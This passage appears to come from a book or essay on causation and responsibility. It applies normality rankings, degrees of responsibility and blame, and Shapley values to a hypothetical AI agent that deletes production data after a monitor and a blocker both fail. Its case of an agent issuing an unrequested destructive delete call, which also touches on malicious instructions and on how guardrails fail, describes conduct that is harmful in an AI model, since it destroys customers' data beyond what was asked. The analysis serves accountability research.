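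Lewis thought it absurd to deny that absences can be causes, since the denial implies that the void of space is not deadly. Beebee accepts this implication and replies that a person in the void dies from a series of events in the body, such as boiling blood, which the usual forces are not there to prevent. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* rejects several arguments for positions like Beebee's, including appeals to a simpler account of what exists. Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, are also dissatisfied with Beebee's view. They would start from contrastive explanations, which address why one thing happened rather than another, and combine these with research into the processes that produced the outcome.

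This dispute matters little to engineers, because "caused by" and "because of" lead to the same repairs. It matters more in law, where liability for a result may require having caused it. The legal theorist Andrew Simester holds that an omission can cause a result, but that one person's failure to prevent a result cannot relieve another person of causal responsibility for it. On that view, a developer whose AI model issued the delete call could not avoid causal responsibility by pointing to the customer's missing gate. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, replies that Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes at all. The law could instead treat failure to prevent a result as a separate ground of responsibility.

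Lewis and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer accept the long list of causes, on which the Queen's failure to water the orchids is as genuine a cause as the gardener's. They think people leave hers out for the same reason they leave out the oxygen when they explain a fire. Lewis said he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination", by which people promote one cause above the rest. Beebee answers that people deny some absences are causes at all, rather than just leaving them out. The orchids would have survived if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail, but most people would deny that the cow's absence killed them. Beebee concedes that this is a guess.

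Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status, which Dowe calls quasi-causation. On this view, the gardener's omission did not strictly cause the plant's death, but watering would have prevented it. Watering by the Queen would have prevented it too, so the view weakens the causal claim without reducing the number of omissions it applies to.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, concludes that the norms must be part of causation itself. Suppose Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. If omissions are never causes, then Barry's failure to water the plant did not cause its death, but if they always are, then so did the same failure by everyone who has never heard of Alice. McGrath finds both results unacceptable, and so counts an omission as a cause only when the missing act is one that would normally have prevented the outcome. Against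 the objection that causation belongs to nature and contains no norms, McGrath replies that it loses its force once the kind of norm involved is clear. Some norms do seem compatible with causation being natural. For example, a heart is supposed to pump blood, and a blocker is supposed to block, whether or not anyone has broken a promise.

Treating absences differently from other causes is especially difficult in software. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) note in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that it is not always clear what counts as an absence. For example, an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath could be described as doing something or as merely not breathing. Configuration files contain many such cases. A product with no approval step behaves identically to one with a setting that approves every request automatically, but the first has an absence where the second has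 an instruction. A broad credential can similarly be described as a permission that somebody granted or a restriction that nobody applied. A verdict on who caused a loss should not depend on which way a programmer happened to write the configuration.

### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock's own proposal is a formal framework that can express all of these positions. They take the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, where a world is an assignment of a value to every variable. To show that a factor is a cause, an investigator has to produce what they call a witness, a world in which the factor is different and the outcome does not happen. They also require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world.

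The idea comes from a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. Halpern gives the example of someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have avoided the delay, but people blame the traffic.

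If several factors have acceptable witnesses, the one with the most normal witness is the best candidate for "the" cause. As a rule of thumb, one world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none have less typical ones. If each world is more typical in some respect, this rule can't rank them.

In the deletion example, the actual world has the call, the broad credential, no gate and a loss. The witness for the call is the world without the call, and the witness for the missing gate is the world with a gate. Each philosophical position amounts to a different ranking of these three worlds:

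| Position | Ranking, most normal first | Is the missing gate a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Absences are never causes | No call; actual world; gate | No |
| Absences are causes without restriction | No call and gate equal; actual world no higher | Yes, as much as the call |
| Absences have a secondary status | No call; gate; actual world no higher than gate | Yes, but less than the call |
| Absences are causes only against a norm | Gate ranks at least as high as the actual world only if somebody was supposed to install one | It depends on the norm |

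Under the last of these rankings, fewer missing safeguards count as causes. In Halpern's example, a hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to a patient called Billy. No doctor treats Billy, and he stays ill. Any of the 100 could have treated him, so under the equations alone all 100 omissions are causes. Halpern then ranks worlds from most to least normal: rank 0 if no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him, rank 1 if the assigned doctor treats him, rank 2 if a doctor is assigned but nobody treats him, and rank 3 if another doctor treats him. The actual world has rank 2. The assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause because its witness, at rank 1, is more normal than the actual world. The other 99 omissions do not count because their witnesses, at rank 3, are less normal. If 100 engineers had permission to halt the deletion and only one was on call, the same ranking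 would select that engineer's omission.

### When the parties dispute the norm

The assigned doctor is easy to identify because the hospital made the assignment, but with agents the parties may disagree about what was normal. Suppose the product maker argues that agents of this kind ordinarily ship without an approval gate and that customers ordinarily give them narrow credentials. The customer argues that permanent deletions ordinarily need approval and that the infrastructure supplier ordinarily issues broad credentials. Both agree that the AI model does not ordinarily issue unwanted delete calls. Let M, S and A again stand for the call, the broad credential and the gate. The product maker's typical values are then M = 0, S = 0, A = 0, and the customer's are M = 0, S = 1, A = 1.

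| Candidate cause | Witness (M, S, A, L) | Product maker's ranking | Customer's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Cause | Cause |
| The broad credential | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Cause | Not a cause |
| The missing gate | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Not a cause | Cause |

The actual world is 1, 1, 0, 1. Adding a gate moves A away from the value the product maker considers typical and changes nothing else the maker considers unusual. The witness is therefore less normal than the actual world, and the missing gate does not count as a cause. For the customer, the same change moves A toward its typical value, so the missing gate can count as a cause. Both sides accept the same equation and facts, but each ranks normality in a way that keeps its own contribution from counting as a cause.

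They might also agree on a ranking that suits them both. Some philosophers hold that only changes can be causes, and Halpern and Hitchcock represent this by treating the state of the system at some starting time as its default. If that time is just before the run, the credential and the missing gate are standing conditions, and the call is the only cause left. This approach is less neutral than it looks, because it always selects whatever acted last, which in an incident with an agent will usually be the model.

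Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that rankings give the modeler a lot of freedom. Anyone can defeat a causal claim by ranking the actual world above every witness for it. They answer that people can defend or attack a ranking with reasons, some of which the law already provides. Legislation sets standards, the terms of a contract serve as norms, and negligence law uses the standard of what a reasonable person would have done. A seat belt that breaks in a crash can count as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the cause is the circumstances of the crash. By the same reasoning, a contract that promised human approval for permanent deletions would defeat the product maker's ranking, whatever other products do.

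The investigator has to be able to apply the norm before knowing what caused the harm. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that "don't cause problems" is no use, because nobody can tell whether a person broke it without first deciding what caused the problem. "Guardrails must prevent data loss" has nearly the same defect. A better norm is "a person must approve every permanent deletion", because the investigator can check whether someone approved a deletion without first deciding what caused the loss.

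A harder problem arises when what usually happens differs from what ought to happen. If most companies run their agents without gates, a missing gate is statistically typical, and a ranking based on frequency would stop counting it as a cause. Beebee's drug company example raises the same problem. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open whether "normal" should mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and psychologists disagree about which has more influence on people's judgments.

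The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a related case, in which the homeowner asks a neighbor to water the flowers but everyone knows that the neighbor is unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbor would be just as much at fault, but that people would attribute less of the causation to the neighbor and some of it to the homeowner for choosing such a person. A company that lets an AI model with a known error rate delete production data is in the homeowner's position. The company's decision to rely on the model is part of the explanation, though this does not excuse the developer for the error rate.

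### Two safeguards that both failed

Suppose now that the company did have protection, in two parts. A monitor reads each call and flags the dangerous ones, and a blocker stops any call that the monitor flags. On the day of the loss the monitor does not flag the delete call, and the blocker is broken anyway. Let F = 1 if the monitor flags the call and B = 1 if the blocker works. With the call and the credential taken as given, the equation is

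L = not (F and B)

| | F | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor mended | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocker mended | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both mended | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fixing either part alone does not change the outcome, so neither failure is a but-for cause, and an investigator who tested one fix at a time would rule out both. The equation has the same form as the one for the two malicious instructions, so the two failures are a joint cause under the 2015 definition, while each is a cause by itself under the older versions.

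The monitor and the blocker could protect the data only by working together. If the company had instead lacked two independent gates, either of which could have stopped the call, each absence would have been a but-for cause.

In the best-known legal example, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a driver rented a car from Saunders System and struck Adams, who sued the company for renting out a car with defective brakes. Witnesses disagreed about whether the brakes were defective, and there was evidence that the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without trying to brake. If the brakes were defective and the driver never used them, the case matches the monitor and the blocker, because working brakes would not have helped unless the driver used them.

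The court did not rule on a case in which both the defective brakes and the driver's failure to brake were established, although textbook discussions often say it did, and that the company escapes liability because the driver would have hit Adams anyway. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, calls the textbook reading a mistake. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (2025), a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, he reads the court as holding that Adams had not proved the brakes defective. The opinion only partly supports this. Sayre, who wrote it for the Supreme Court of Alabama, found the evidence on the brakes irreconcilable, with no clear balance in favor of Adams. But the court sent the case back because the trial judge had refused two jury instructions that the company wanted. Sayre thought the company was entitled to them if the jury believed that the driver had not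 tried to brake.

Wright's own solution for such a case depends on timing. An omission causes harm by making a protective process fail, and nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. The cause is therefore the first omission that makes the process certain to fail. If the brakes were defective before the driver reached the crossing, the defect was a cause of the injury, and the driver's failure to brake was not. By the same reasoning, if the agent's blocker broke on Monday and the monitor missed the call on Tuesday, the broken blocker is the cause.

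One could argue just as well for the opposite answer. The blocker was never called on, so its defect had no chance to matter, and the monitor's failure to send a flag let the call through. Structural equations can represent either view. Let W = 1 if the blocker receives a flag and fails to act on it, so that W = F and not B, and L = not F or W. In the actual incident, W = 0. If we hold W at 0 and change F to 1, the data survive, so under the 2015 definition the monitor's failure is a cause by itself and the blocker's is not part of one. The result is reversed if we replace W with V, which equals 1 if a working blocker receives no flag. The equations are then V = B and not F, and L = not B or V.

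When two agents sent the same delete call, an investigator could check a storage log to see which call took effect. Two omissions leave no such entry, because W and V both describe things that did not happen. Wright's rule relies instead on when a component broke, which an investigator can often establish. But under this rule, nothing the monitor misses counts as a cause while the blocker stays broken. A report could therefore name the blocker alone, and the company could fix it and lose another volume the next week. The joint verdict is safer because it identifies both components as needing repair.

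Wright contrasts Saunders with a 2025 case in Florida, where a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to pick up a phone and missed a stop sign and a junction. The car's design let the accelerator override its automatic braking. Wright regards the car's failure to stop itself as a but-for cause, and the driver's inattention as another if an attentive driver would have had time to stop. Tesla's failure to make sure that drivers watched the road was also a but-for cause, but only if this driver, when watching the road, would have noticed the danger and braked in time. The driver and the automatic system were independent protections, like the two gates, so holding both Tesla and the driver liable requires no special theory of overdetermination.

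### Switching a safeguard off

In the original example, nobody built a gate. Suppose instead that the product came with one and an engineer turned it off the week before. Let D = 1 if the engineer turns the gate off, so A = not D. Leaving the gate on would have saved the data, so the engineer's act is a but-for cause. Philosophers call this structure double prevention, because the act prevents something that would have prevented the loss.

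The engineer acted, but the action affected the data only through an absence. Anyone who holds that absences cause nothing must also say that the engineer did not cause the loss, which is hard to accept. Schaffer gives the example of a gun whose trigger works by removing a catch that holds back a spring, where pulling the trigger does not cause the shot if double prevention is not causation.

Hall describes a case with the same structure in which Billy flies a bombing mission and destroys the target. An enemy pilot would have shot Billy down, but a malfunction prevented this. The malfunction is as necessary for the bombing as the trigger is for the shot, but few people would call it a cause of the explosion. For agents, the counterpart would be a bug that stops an unrelated program from starting, when that program would by chance have locked the storage volume and blocked the deletion. A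 normality ranking distinguishes this bug from the engineer's act if the gate was supposed to protect the volume and the other program was not.

Whether an absence is abnormal does not always settle whether it is a cause. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms that work by double prevention are counterexamples to the two most influential accounts that count only abnormal absences as causes. Suppose a storage system places a hold on every deletion, and an approval removes the hold. After an approval, the hold is absent, exactly as the designers intended, but its absence is still an essential step in how the volume was deleted. An account restricted to abnormal absences leaves out that step, so an investigator who looked only for abnormalities could miss how the system worked.

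Double prevention is more complicated when an outsider exploits it. Halpern describes a legal doctrine under which a later person's deliberate act can displace an earlier person's carelessness. If Anne spills gasoline and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but if Bob throws the cigarette maliciously, she is not. Halpern treats this as another effect of normality, since deliberate malice is abnormal. The doctrine is a weak excuse for an engineer who switched off a filter for malicious instructions before an attacker's instruction got through, because the filter was there to stop attacks, and an attack is not abnormal where attacks are expected.

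### A safeguard behind a safeguard

Redundant guardrails create a similar puzzle when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a classifier stops the delete call, and an approval gate behind it would otherwise have done so. Let C = 1 if the classifier stops the call, R = 1 if the gate is in place, and G = 1 if the gate stops the call, so that G = 1 exactly when R = 1 and C = 0. The data survive if C or G equals 1. This is preempted prevention, and its equations match those for a backup agent that acts only when the first one does not. If we remove only the classifier, the data still survive, but if we also hold G at its actual value of 0, they are lost. The classifier's action is therefore an actual cause of the data's survival, and the presence of the gate is not.

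The verdict fits what happened but is a poor guide to the value of each guardrail. The classifier gets the credit only because the call reached it first, and the gate would get it if the company reversed the order. Removing one guardrail at a time is no better a guide, because neither removal makes a difference while the other guardrail remains. A company that ran both tests could conclude that it needs neither guardrail, remove both, and lose its data at the next bad call. To measure the value of either guardrail, the company has to test it with the other disabled.

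A guardrail can also count as a cause of a good outcome when it stopped nothing. In a standard example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the victim's life would have depended on it had there been poison. A vendor could similarly argue that its gate saved the data in a run where the model never issued a delete call.

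Halpern and Hitchcock offer two ways to avoid counting the antidote as a cause. First, if people do not typically add either poison or antidote to coffee, the world with poison and no antidote cannot be ranked against the actual world by normality, so it cannot serve as a witness. The second, which they suggest may be better, needs no ranking. It adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralized any poison, and because the antidote neutralized none, it is no longer a cause. For the gate, the matching variable is whether it ever stopped a call, which a log can record.

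### Norms in people's judgments

Psychological experiments show that norms affect which causes people name, even when nobody disputes the facts. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a philosophy department where a receptionist kept pens on a desk. Administrative assistants were allowed to take them and professors were not, though both regularly did. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each took a pen, and later the receptionist had none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement, either that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

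The receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left theirs alone, and the two acts were equally common, so the difference seems to come from the rule. When Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, they found a smaller effect in the same direction, with average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. Since 4 is the midpoint, their participants were on average neutral about the professor, whereas Knobe and Fraser's participants had clearly agreed.

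In another version, professors were allowed to take pens. The professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, though the assistant's conduct was the same. People seem to judge causes partly in comparison with each other, so one person's breach of a rule makes another person's contribution look smaller. In an incident review, learning that a customer had ignored a security policy could make the AI model's mistake seem less of a cause, even with no new evidence about the model.

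These experiments concern two actions, so they do not show directly how people judge a missing check. Other research suggests that norms influence causal judgments more generally. Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found that people with different moral views of abortion judged the cause of a miscarriage differently. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe found that causal judgments also depend on whether a machine is working as it should, which suggests people would judge a broken blocker more harshly than one nobody had built.

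Many philosophers regard this sensitivity as a mistake. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. On this view, people confuse the causes of an event with the causes worth mentioning, and an investigator should try to keep the two separate.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue instead that selecting causes is part of the purpose of the concept of causation. People look for the cause of a bad outcome largely because they want to know what to change, and it usually makes more sense to correct a departure from a good rule than to alter something that was in order. If professors take pens against the rules, the department should enforce the rules rather than forbid the assistants to take pens. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgments about the actual cause depend on norms as well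 as on the equations, and they think it is wrong to expect such judgments to be as objective as the equations.

This defense covers some norms better than others. A deployment policy or a contract identifies something a company can correct, and the investigator can cite it to people who disagree. But Mark Alicke found that people are also more likely to judge that someone caused a bad outcome when they think badly of that person. Disliking a vendor doesn't identify anything to fix, so the argument from usefulness doesn't support blaming the vendor on that basis. When a report names a single cause, it can be hard to tell whether a norm or dislike influenced the choice. This is easier if the investigator first lists every factor the outcome depended on, including joint causes like the monitor and the blocker, and then states which norm puts one of them ahead of the others and who had agreed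 to that norm before the loss.

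## Dividing responsibility among several causes

To split a payment between the developer of a model and the maker of its guardrails, an insurer needs a measure of how responsible each cause was, as well as a complete list of causes. The two best-known measures are the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value, which can give quite different numbers for the same failure.

The monitor and blocker that both failed make a good test case once the model's call becomes a variable too. Let M = 1 if the model issues the harmful call, and as before let F = 1 if the monitor flags it and B = 1 if the blocker works. Then

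L = M and not (F and B)

On the day of the loss, M = 1, F = 0 and B = 0. Correcting the model's call alone would have saved the data. Repairing both the monitor and the blocker would also have saved it, but repairing only one of them would not.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has degree 1.

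In the test case, the loss already depends on the model's call, so k = 0 and the call has degree 1. The monitor becomes decisive only after someone repairs the blocker, so k = 1 and its degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the blocker's degree is also 1/2. The three degrees can add up to 2 because they are not shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They recommend the measure for checking fault tolerance, where a degree of 1 means that nothing else made up for the component's failure.

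Halpern later called this formula "admittedly a naive definition". Suppose one voter controls a block of 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. If they can split their blocks, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. One alternative is to count how many changes make a factor decisive. In the first example, three of the eight ways of moving the larger voter's votes make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree is 3/8. Halpern cites some evidence that people judge responsibility by roughly the original formula, and later evidence that they also count how many changes make a factor decisive.

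### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility is calculated from known facts. Chockler and Halpern calculate the degree of blame by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. This is why the nine marksmen with blanks share the blame.

Suppose an engineer knowingly ships the monitor with a gap, is sure that a harmful call will come through it, and is 90% sure that the blocker works. The gap's degree of responsibility is 1 if the blocker works, because the gap alone then decides the outcome, and 1/2 if the blocker is broken. The engineer's degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. This is nearly twice the monitor's actual degree of responsibility, 1/2, because the engineer believed that the gap alone would probably decide the outcome. If the engineer had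 put the chance of a harmful call at 1 in 100, the degree of blame would be 0.0095.

Because blame depends so much on beliefs, the parties will argue about whose beliefs to use, and from when. Chockler and Halpern allow for what the person believed, ought to have believed, or believes after the event, and note that different legal theories have used all three. In one of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises the chance that a neighbor catches a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbor $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbor has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spray caused it, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributed to the spraying is $100. Similarly, a developer whose update raised a model's rate of harmful calls from 2 to 3 in 10,000 would have a degree of blame of about 1/3 after one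 of those calls destroyed a volume.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in a 1953 paper on dividing the gains from cooperation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it the canonical starting point for allocating contributions. Researchers have applied it to the steps of agents' runs and to the money lost in those runs.

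To use it here, imagine repairing the three components one at a time and crediting whichever repair first saves the data. The answer depends on the order, so we go through all six:

| Order of repair | Repair that saves the data |
|---|---|
| M, F, B | M |
| M, B, F | M |
| F, M, B | M |
| B, M, F | M |
| F, B, M | B |
| B, F, M | F |

The model's share is 2/3, and the monitor and the blocker get 1/6 each. The shares are the same if we start from a sound system and add the failures one by one until the data are lost.

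In general, let v(S) be the benefit of repairing the set of components S, which here is 1 if the data survive and 0 if they do not. With n components, the share of component i is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, meaning what its repair adds to the repairs in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

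The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only formula that meets three reasonable requirements, as Young proved in 1985. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses these requirements to divide blame. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole. Symmetry requires that renaming the parties not change their shares. Strong monotonicity requires that if a party contributes at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, its share in the first is at least as large. The Shapley value also gives nothing to a component that never makes a difference. Efficiency is the requirement most open to doubt. The philosopher Cooper compared some collective responsibility to the flavor of a stew, which comes from the combination and can't be divided into definite portions for each ingredient.

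| Component | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Model's call | 1 | 2/3 |
| Monitor | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Blocker | 1/2 | 1/6 |

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility is comparable across causal models, while a Shapley-type value compares the players within one causal model. An engineer checking whether the AI model's call was more critical in this incident than in last month's should therefore use the degree, and an insurer dividing a single loss should use the Shapley value. For example, a voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, but the Shapley value gives the first voter all of the responsibility and the second one hundredth of it.

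Neither the degree of responsibility nor the Shapley value necessarily reflects the size of a contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999 pounds. Chockler and Halpern think the first person should bear more responsibility, and propose putting weights on the variables. But removing either load would save the porch, so even their weighted formula gives both people the same degree of responsibility, and the Shapley value gives each a half.

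### Groups that could have coordinated

Suppose the monitor's team knew that the blocker was broken, and the blocker's team knew that the monitor missed calls like this one. Each team could truthfully say that fixing its own component would not have stopped the call. Friedenberg and Halpern describe the same problem among 100 fishermen at a lake where overfishing by any ten will kill all the fish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too. An earlier measure of blameworthiness depends on how much a person believed they could lower the chance of the outcome and what they would have had to give up to do so. Every fisherman scores close to 0 on that measure, though the group is plainly to blame.

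Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group's blame. They calculate it as the amount by which coordination could have lowered the chance of the outcome, multiplied by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of coordinating and N sets how much cost counts. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines share much more blame than fishermen with no common language. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. The two teams might have needed only a shared list of known faults to coordinate, which would make their joint blame high.

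Each member's blameworthiness is sensitive to what people believed. Suppose a bill needs four votes to pass in a committee of seven, five members vote no, and everyone's beliefs are held fixed. For one set of beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390. The blameworthiness of a member who voted no is 0.073 if switching would have cost them 2,000 units and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. A member who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because they could have put pressure on the others. An investigator would rarely have good enough evidence for figures this precise.

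### Agents that act in sequence

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each party only one action, but an agent takes many, and later actions respond to earlier ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies sequences in which each participant sees part of the situation and chooses its next action based on what it has seen so far.

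In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because, with the assassin's action held fixed, the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues require the cause and the actions held fixed to be minimal when taken together, which leaves the assassin's act as the only cause. A company that can scan either web pages or support tickets for malicious instructions is in the bodyguard's position if the attacker can see which it scans.

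Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that an agent could reduce its degree of responsibility by being persistent. Suppose an agent issues a delete call, and would have issued it at the next step if it hadn't at this one. Saving the data takes two changes, so the agent's degree is 1/2, whereas an agent that would have tried only once has degree 1. They correct this by not counting the changes needed in the agent's own later behavior, which gives both agents a degree of 1.

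They tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, with 12 actions per game. By their requirement that the agent would have had the same information when it acted, the 2015 definition wrongly treated at least two actions as parts of causes in half the games or more. When they corrected for violations of their requirements, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. One short game ended in a draw but would have been won under any of 19 minimal sets of changes, and which agent had the higher degree of responsibility depended on how those sets were weighted.

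When agents make decisions in sequence, the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for performing better. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated one agent moving through a grid and an overseer that could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overseer performed best when it had an accurate picture of the first agent, but its Shapley blame was not lowest in that case. The paper also proves that no method can at once distribute all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, spare those who make no difference, and never blame an agent more for performing better.

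Their alternative, average participation, does not distribute all the blame. For each possible group, it divides the improvement that group could have made equally among the members that contribute to it, then averages over the groups. In the test case, it assigns 1/3 of the blame to the model and 4/21 each to the monitor and the blocker, leaving 2/7 unassigned. Even so, it guarantees only a weaker form of the rule against blaming better performance.

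Triantafyllou and colleagues also hold that nobody should receive more blame because the investigator is uncertain. Suppose the investigator cannot tell from the logs whether the blocker worked. The Shapley shares for model, monitor and blocker are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 if it did not work, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 if it did. Giving each component its lowest possible share yields 1/2, 1/6 and 0, which leaves a third of the loss unassigned. That seems fairer than guessing, though somebody must still bear that third.

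Chance can also reduce the total responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. There was therefore a 0.12 chance that both would fail and crash anyway, so they share only the remaining 0.88. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because braking by the first would have been more likely to prevent the crash. By the same calculation, when somebody has left a guardrail switched off, its vendor would bear less responsibility if the guardrail was weak than if it was strong.

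When an orchestrating agent's action does harm through its sub-agents, the investigator may also want to divide the action's effect among them. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide the effect of a single action among the agents that respond to it.

### Splitting one component into two

Shares can change when the investigator describes the same incident in finer detail. Suppose the harmful call took a bad plan and a bad command, and correcting either would have prevented it. Or suppose the blocker had two parts, both broken, and needed both to work. The Shapley shares come out as follows:

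| Description | Model | Monitor | Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three components | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Model's call split in two | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Blocker split in two | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Splitting the call adds a sixth of the loss to the model's share. Splitting the blocker doesn't change the blocker's total share, but it halves the monitor's. The monitor's degree of responsibility also falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, because two other parts must now change before changing the monitor would make a difference.

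*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in payments for training data. If two providers are both necessary, each gets half, but if one of them registers under two names and all three names are necessary, its total rises to 2/3. The paper proves that no payment rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and remove the incentive to split. In weighted voting, however, *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves that a player who splits in two can never double its share.

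Burnat and Davidson address this by grouping the pieces before computing shares. An investigator could group an agent's components by the party that controls them, but this choice also affects the result. If one company made both the monitor and the blocker, and they are treated as a single guardrail, then repairing either the model or the guardrail saves the data. The model and the guardrail each get 1/2, although the monitor and the blocker together got only 1/3 when counted separately. Grouping by party is still probably the better choice for dividing a payment, because contracts usually identify the parties before anyone knows who would gain from a different grouping.

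### Duty and foreseeability

The basic formulas for both measures leave out what each party was supposed to do. The blocker's maker would still have a Shapley share of 1/6 even if it had promised to test the blocker daily and never did. The model's developer would still have 2/3 even if it had warned every customer that the model occasionally makes harmful calls.

The degree of blame accounts for foreseeability, and Halpern accounts for duty by considering only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Halpern's restriction can give the wrong result. Suppose the monitor was supposed to flag the call, but nobody was supposed to keep the blocker working. The guardrails could have saved the data only if both had worked. A world where both worked is more normal than the actual one because the monitor works, but less normal because the blocker does, so the two worlds cannot be ranked and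 the alternative is excluded. The monitor's degree of responsibility then falls to 0 along with the blocker's, even though the monitor failed to do its job.

Shares of causal responsibility cover only one stage of a legal dispute. Chockler and Halpern imagine two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability the owner can recover the full $100 from either of them. Friedenberg and Halpern note that relative blame is likely to matter afterwards, when the one who paid tries to recover part of the money from the other. They also report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage from each party's act depends on the acts before it, and found that the results fit some earlier case law. A court could first decide who breached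 a duty and then divide the loss only among those parties. If the makers of the monitor and the blocker each breached a duty and the model's developer did not, the two makers would each bear half the loss.

### The work of computing shares

An exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every set of repairs. There are 8 such sets for three components and more than a million for 20. Chockler and Halpern showed that computing the degree of responsibility is also, as far as anyone knows, intractable in general.

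Responsibility is easier to compute for some kinds of problem. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, prove that for many team plans the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, search for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples alternatives instead of trying them all. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the Shapley value that still satisfies its axioms and handles over a thousand times as many agents as earlier work reported.

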